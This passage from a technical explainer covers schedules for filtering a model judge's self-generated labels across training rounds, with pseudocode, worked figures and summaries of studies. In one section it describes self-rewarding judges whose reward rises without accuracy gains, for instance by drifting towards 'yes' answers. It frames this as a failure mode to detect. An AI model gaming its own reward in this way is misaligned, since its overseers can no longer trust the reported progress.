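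## Tightening the filter over training rounds

Most experiments in the previous section filter a set of labels once and train on the result. A developer can also repeat the process, using each new judge to label the next batch of pairs. Because the judge's mistakes change from round to round, the best filter may change too. A tightening schedule requires more agreement in later rounds.

No published study appears to compare order, judgment and output consistency under a filtering schedule that adapts to the judge. The case for tightening therefore rests on calculations about label noise and on studies of related methods, though some of those studies are evidence against tightening.

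### A three-round schedule

In each round, the current judge labels a pool of pairs, the filter selects some of the labels, and the developer trains the next judge on them. The developer changes the filter's rule before the next round. The judge should stay fixed while it labels a pool, so that all the labels in a round have the same source. *ImageRSI* (2026), a system that generates and repairs images, updates its judge only between rounds of data collection.

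The schedule below starts with order consistency, then adds a vote threshold, and finally requires agreement from other referees:

```
judge = base_model
for round in 1, 2, 3:
    n, need = (1, 1) if round == 1 else (5, 4)
    kept = []
    for pair in new_pairs(round):
        ab = count_votes(judge, pair, order="AB", votes=n)
        ba = count_votes(judge, pair, order="BA", votes=n)
        label = the response with at least `need` votes in both ab and ba
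        if no response qualifies:
            continue
        if round == 3 and any other referee, in either order,
                          does not pick label:
            continue
        kept.append((pair, label))
    candidate = train(base_model, kept)
    if error(candidate, human_pairs) >= error(judge, human_pairs):
        break
    judge = candidate
return judge
```

The function `count_votes` translates positions back into responses. `human_pairs` contains human-labeled pairs that are never used for training. With two other referees, the schedule takes 2 calls per pair in the first round, up to 10 in the second and up to 14 in the third.

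The swap check comes first because weak judges often follow the order of the responses, and the check detects this with little compute. The judges in *Foundational Automatic Evaluators* (2025) became steadily more order-consistent as they trained on more data, so a swap check alone may remove fewer pairs in later rounds. The check also misses many errors. In *Becoming Experienced Judges* (2025), order-consistent verdicts were wrong on 340 of 999 pairs from one benchmark (34%) and on 117 of 863 from another (14%).

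The vote threshold in the second round mainly separates clear pairs from close ones. If each vote is right 95% of the time regardless of order, requiring four of five votes in each order keeps 96% of pairs, compared with 91% for one vote in each order. If each vote is right only 60% of the time, the four-of-five rule keeps 12% of pairs, compared with 52% for one vote in each order.

The third round is meant to catch the judge's stable biases, but by then the judge has already trained on them twice. Extra referees also did better than repeated votes in the earlier comparison of filters. A developer who can add only one filter to the swap check should therefore add the other referees in the second round instead of repeated votes.

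### When a stricter rule starts to pay

Suppose that each round starts with 10,000 new pairs, and that the developer can choose between a loose and a strict rule. The figures are invented, and the last column uses the (1 − 2e)² rule from the section on combining the checks:

| Judge | Rule | Labels kept | Label error rate | Worth in clean labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak early judge | Loose | 7,000 | 30% | 1,120 |
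| Weak early judge | Strict | 1,000 | 10% | 640 |
| Better later judge | Loose | 8,000 | 20% | 2,880 |
| Better later judge | Strict | 4,000 | 5% | 3,240 |

The loose rule is better for the early judge and the strict rule is better for the later one, because the later judge produces four times as many labels that pass the strict rule. The early judge produces so few that the developer also needs the labels that only the loose rule keeps. The error rate among those extra labels is similar in both rounds, at 33% in the early round and 35% in the later one, so it does not explain why the better rule changes.

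The strict rule's advantage in the later round is small. If it kept 3,500 labels instead of 4,000, they would be worth 2,835 clean ones, and the loose rule would be better again. The loose rule would also be better if the training method came close to the theoretical limit of n(1 − 2e), under which the loose set would be worth 4,800 clean labels and the strict set 3,600.

The best rule can also become looser again as the judge improves, because once most labels are right, a strict filter mainly discards good ones. Suppose a third, even better judge yields 9,000 labels at 10% error under the loose rule and 6,000 at 2% under the strict one. These are equivalent to 5,760 and 5,530 clean labels, so the developer should loosen the filter.

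Giving less weight to labels that fail the strict rule, instead of dropping them, can avoid having to choose between the two rules. With the best weights for random errors, the early set is worth 1,307 clean labels and the later one 3,600, more than under either rule alone. Between the two rounds, the weight of a borderline label relative to a strict one falls from 0.42 to 0.33, a much gentler tightening than dropping borderline labels entirely.

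### Letting the data set the rule

Tightening the filter on a fixed calendar relies on the judge improving on schedule. A developer can instead set a target retention, the minimum share of pairs to keep, such as 40%. In each round, the developer tries several rules on a sample of the pool and picks the strictest one that meets the target. In the example above, the developer would use the loose rule for the early judge, because the strict rule keeps only 10% of pairs, and switch to the strict rule for the later judge.

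A retention target needs no human labels, but it can be misleading because consistency sometimes rises while accuracy falls, as happened late in the *Rehearse* runs. It would also loosen the filter when the new pairs are harder, which is when mistakes are most likely.

The other alternative is to use an audited error rate. The developer applies the candidate rules to a few hundred human-labeled pairs, estimates how many labels each rule would keep and how many of those would be wrong, and picks the rule whose labels are worth the most clean ones. This is the better guide, but it is imprecise. With 300 audited pairs, the later judge's strict rule would keep about 120, of which 6 would be wrong. The 95% interval for its error rate runs from 1.9% to 10.6%, so the 4,000 labels could be worth anywhere from 2,500 to 3,700 clean ones, a range that includes the loose rule's 2,880. An audit is unlikely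 to settle small differences, so a developer should change the rule only when the difference is clear.

### Fixed rules that keep more each round

Even a fixed rule can let in more pairs as the judge improves. In *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations*, Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a judge of answers about images over four rounds, starting from Llama-3.2-11B. They built pairs in which one answer was expected to be better. For captions and other long answers, the model wrote a response and then a version with deliberate errors, such as a wrong color or number. For questions with short answers, the model answered 16 times. If the most frequent answer appeared at least five times, it became the better response, and a different answer, picked at random, became the worse one.

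The filter kept a pair only if the judge picked the expected winner in both orders. This is stricter than an ordinary swap check because it also rejects consistent verdicts that contradict the expected label. The rule never changed, but the share of data it kept rose from 19% with the untrained judge to 43% by the fourth round. Random guessing with one vote in each order would keep 25%, more than the untrained judge's 19%, so that judge probably had a strong position bias.

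Accuracy on two benchmarks also rose, though unevenly:

| Judge | VL-RewardBench | Multimodal RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 38.3% | 49.9% |
| Round 1 | 45.2% | 51.9% |
| Round 2 | 52.1% | 52.1% |
| Round 3 | 48.8% | 53.8% |
| Round 4 | 53.8% | 53.9% |

The drop on VL-RewardBench in the third round shows the risk of stopping at the first bad result, as the pseudocode above does. Lin and colleagues instead stopped when a benchmark had improved by less than 1% over three rounds. The gains also varied by topic. Accuracy on safety questions rose only from 31.7% to 32.9%, probably because the training pairs included no examples of harmful content.

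One comparison supports keeping more labels even when they are less clean. For short-answer questions, Lin and colleagues built some pairs by majority vote and others from the correct answers in the original datasets. Judges trained on the majority-vote pairs did better, by an average of 8.6% on reasoning and 9.5% on visual questions. The filter had kept more of the majority-vote pairs. Reducing them to the same number as the correct-answer pairs shrank the lead but did not remove it, and the remaining lead has no tested explanation.

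Wang and colleagues also used a fixed rule over several rounds in *Self-Taught Evaluators*, keeping a judgment only if it matched the known winner. They expected the training set to grow as the judge got more pairs right, which would give it a kind of automatic curriculum. Their results show that accuracy and consistency can move separately:

| | Untrained | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
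|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on RewardBench | 75.4% | 83.9% | 86.0% | 87.5% | 87.7% | 88.3% |
| Agreement with people on MT-Bench | 77.8% | 79.0% | 78.7% | 78.9% | 77.5% | 78.9% |
| Accuracy on HelpSteer2 | 65.5% | 68.4% | 69.5% | 70.8% | 71.4% | 71.0% |
| Flip rate on HelpSteer2 | 18% | 18% | 21% | 19% | 19% | 21% |

The last row is calculated from the reported shares of pairs that each judge got right on average and in both orders. On HelpSteer2, a set of human-rated responses, the judge became more accurate but no more consistent. A swap check would have kept 82% of the untrained judge's verdicts and 79% of the final judge's. The kept verdicts would have been 69% accurate for the untrained judge and 77% accurate for the final judge, an improvement that the retention rate would not have shown.

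Whether later rounds appear to help depends on the benchmark. RewardBench scores rose steadily over five rounds, while agreement with people on MT-Bench hardly changed after the first.

### Moving towards harder pairs

Tightening tends to remove close pairs, which may be the ones a judge still needs to learn from. In *Self-Evolved Reward Learning for LLMs*, Huang, Fan and colleagues (2024) therefore change the filter to bring in harder pairs. They first train a reward model on 15% of a human-labeled dataset. The model then labels the remaining pairs. In each round, they keep the labels that pass a filter and add them to the training data from earlier rounds.

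The reward model estimates the probability that each response is good. The first filter keeps a pair if one response is above 0.55 and the other below 0.45. Once too few pairs qualify (fewer than about 600 in one dataset), a second filter keeps pairs whose probabilities differ by at least 0.3, even if both responses appear good or both appear bad. Training stops when too few pairs pass the second filter.

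The second filter admits comparisons between responses of similar quality but requires more confidence about which is better, so it isn't simply looser than the first. With a required gap of 0.3, a pair with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.60 fails the first filter and passes the second, while a pair with 0.56 and 0.44 passes the first and fails the second. A developer could do something similar with model judges by admitting close pairs in later rounds, but only when several judges agree on the winner.

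The first round raised accuracy by an average of 4.5 points. The second used more easy pairs, but it helped least and made one model worse. The third used the harder pairs and brought further gains. Over all rounds, accuracy rose by an average of 7.9 points across 12 combinations of model and dataset, which left the models only 0.3 points behind those trained on all the human labels.

This fits the idea that easy pairs stop being useful but does not prove it, because the third round added data as well as changing the filter, and the main results include no third round that kept the first filter. The 15% of human labels also gave the model a foundation that a judge trained only on its own verdicts would lack.

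Older methods for training on noisy or missing labels moved in both directions too. Co-teaching, which Bo Han and colleagues introduced in 2018, trains two neural networks at once. Each network picks the examples with the smallest loss in a batch and passes them to the other for training. The share that it drops rises over time:

drop share = τ · min(t/T, 1)

where t is the current pass over the data, T is the pass at which the share stops rising, and τ is the estimated label error rate. With τ = 20% and T = 10, co-teaching drops 2% of examples in the first pass and 20% from the tenth onward. Networks tend to learn common patterns first and memorize wrong labels later, so the filter can start gently.

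This reason for tightening does not apply directly to judges, because a new judge produces new labels in every round. In co-teaching, the labels stay the same, so the risk of memorizing them grows as training continues. The exchange between two networks is more relevant to judges because it makes either network less likely to reinforce its own mistakes.

In semi-supervised learning, a model labels unlabeled examples and trains on the labels it is confident about. FixMatch (2020) uses a fixed confidence threshold, typically 95% for images. FreeMatch (2022) raises the threshold as the model's confidence grows, which resembles a tightening schedule. Curriculum labeling (2020) loosens the filter, starting with the most confident fifth of the predictions and then accepting larger shares.

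A direct test for judges would compare four filter schedules: always loose, always strict, tightening, and loosening. Each would start from the same model and use the same number of calls, and the test would score the final judges on the same unfiltered, human-labeled pairs. Running each schedule with one check at a time, and then with all three, would also show which kind of consistency matters most in each round.

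### More consistent without being more accurate

A judge that trains on its own agreed verdicts can become more consistent while making just as many mistakes. Suppose a judge is always right on 700 of 1,000 pairs, always wrong on 100, and guesses afresh each time on the other 200. The swap check keeps half of the guessed pairs, and half of those have the wrong label. Suppose also that the next judge learns to give a fixed answer wherever the first one guessed, and that half of these answers are wrong:

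| | First judge | Next judge |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a single verdict | 80% | 80% |
| Pairs that flip | 10% | 0% |
| Retention under the swap check | 90% | 100% |
| Error rate among the kept labels | 16.7% | 20% |

Consistency and retention have both improved, but the kept labels are worse. A stricter filter no longer helps, because the judge gives the same verdict however many times the developer repeats the question, so every verdict passes. If this happens early in a tightening schedule, the vote threshold in the second round removes no labels, and only the other judges in the third round can remove the errors.

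Liu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *RecurSE*, studied a judge that supplies its own training reward. The judge decides whether a response meets each of several written requirements. A copy of the judge then grades the judge's reasoning, and that grade is the reward. The copy receives the judge's new weights after every training step, and the reward uses no human labels.

In one version, both the judge and its copy answered yes or no. During training, the average reward rose from 0.465 to 0.698, but validation accuracy only went from 72.9% to 73.0%. The share of "yes" answers rose from 73.0% to 79.1%, because training that made the judge say "yes" more often had the same effect on its copy. When the copy instead gave a grade from 0 to 4, accuracy rose from 72.4% to 78.7%. The reward rose by a similar amount in both versions, so the reward curves alone would not have shown which one improved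 accuracy.

The RecurSE experiments also compared different sources of reward, including the judge's own majority vote. Each cell shows accuracy at the selected checkpoint and at the end of training:

| Source of the reward | Hard requirements | HealthBench | RubricBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained judge | 60.8% | 82.5% | 76.0% |
| Copy updated at every step | 73.7% → 75.9% | 85.9% → 82.9% | 79.1% → 77.8% |
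| Frozen copy | 62.7% → 61.3% | 85.0% → 76.0% | 76.5% → 77.8% |
| Larger outside model | 73.1% → 72.4% | 79.8% → 79.7% | 79.9% → 79.4% |
| Judge's own majority | 65.3% → 56.5% | 82.5% → 83.5% | 73.1% → 73.0% |

The judge trained to agree with its own majority vote scored 4.3 points lower than the untrained judge on the hard requirements. This test has only about 250 requirements, so the difference could be chance. The 3-point loss on RubricBench is less likely to be chance because it covers 2,294 comparisons between responses, and comparing responses is the same kind of task as labeling pairs. The trained judge gained a point on HealthBench.

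Even the best method deteriorated with too much training. With an updated copy, accuracy kept rising to the end on the hard requirements but fell on the two benchmarks in the table. On the full set of requirements for similar prompts, accuracy rose from 92.1% to 95.3% and then dropped to 89.7%. A developer who checked only the hard requirements would have kept training and ended up with a worse judge for most other purposes.

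*J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) provides less direct evidence by comparing its method with R-Zero, which rewards a model for giving the answer that most of its own samples give. R-Zero's scores peaked in the second round and then declined, while J-Zero's kept rising through the tenth. But the two methods differ in many ways, including that J-Zero starts with a ready-made reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, so the difference in scores does not measure the harm from majority voting alone.

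Such a decline is not inevitable. *SEIF* (2026) trains a model to follow instructions and uses the improving model as its own judge and filter. Over three rounds, the judge's and filter's agreement with human labels fluctuated only slightly. Three rounds may be too few to show a slow drift, but the schedule above would also run for only three.

### Signs and remedies

The main warning sign is that retention or agreement rises but the error rate on human-labeled pairs does not fall. Another is a shift in the verdicts, such as the growing share of "yes" answers in RecurSE. Similarly, with pairwise labels, the longer or first-placed response may start winning more often. Results that improve on one test but fall on several others are also a reason to stop.

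Keeping a frozen judge for comparison helps developers detect drift. It can be a copy of an early judge or, preferably, a model from another developer, and it labels the same set of pairs in every round. If the new judge agrees with itself more and with the frozen judge less, a person needs to check what changed. The disagreement doesn't prove a fault, because the new judge may simply have become better than the frozen one.

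Frozen models work less well as the only source of training signal. In RecurSE, the frozen copy gave almost no lasting gain on the hard requirements. In J-Zero, a run with a frozen judge kept up for three rounds, then leveled off and finished 1.7 points lower on tasks with checkable answers and 4.4 points lower on open-ended ones. Chu and colleagues say this happened because the frozen judge could no longer tell the improved answers apart. The larger outside model in RecurSE was a better teacher. The judge it taught barely changed between the selected checkpoint and the end of training, but it also lost accuracy on HealthBench.

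Fresh human labels provide the evidence that models cannot. Liu and colleagues used 100 human-checked prompts to decide when to stop RecurSE, without ever training on them. Their measure combines the judge's accuracy A with the copy's average grading error e, expressed as a share of the grading scale:

V = (A + 2(1 − e))/3

The error counts double because training compares two grades, and each can be off by e. V peaked at 0.742 around step 130 of 200, just before the other tests declined. Its 95% interval ran from 0.685 to 0.797, so it can be used to find a good range of steps but not an exact one. The peak value implies that the copy's grades were still off by about one point on average at the best checkpoint, so a judge can learn from a fairly inaccurate grader if the ranking of its grades is good enough.

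The human labels should include pairs that the filter rejected. The developer should also replace the labels from time to time, because repeatedly choosing rules and checkpoints that score well on them will gradually fit the judge to them.

Wang and colleagues trained every new judge from the original model, so an earlier judge's mistakes could reach a later one only through the labels it produced. Lin and colleagues continued training the previous judge, which can also preserve behaviors that the new data never exercises. Restarting from the original model takes more training and does not correct the labels, so it works best alongside a check from outside the loop.

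The most thorough remedy is to take the labels from something other than the judge's opinion. J-Zero trains its judge on two types of answer pairs. In the first, the answer from a model trained to answer questions is labeled better than the answer from a model trained only to invent them. In the second, an answer assembled from solutions to smaller subtasks is labeled better than one written in a single attempt.

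Chu and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 check these labels in both orders. In the first round, it agreed with 87.9% of the labels of the first type but only 21.1% of the second, because the model being trained was not yet good enough at the subtasks. Agreement on the second type did not pass 50% until the fourth round and later reached 70% to 80%, while agreement on the first type fell to about 66% as the questions became harder.

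J-Zero used both types from the start. If the first round contained equal numbers of each, about 45% of its labels were wrong, so by the (1 − 2e)² rule they were nearly worthless. The frozen judge did about as well as the trained one in those early rounds, so training the judge was probably not helping yet. An audit in each round would have shown when to add the second type and when to rely less on the first. A schedule that only tightens an agreement threshold could not have shown this.
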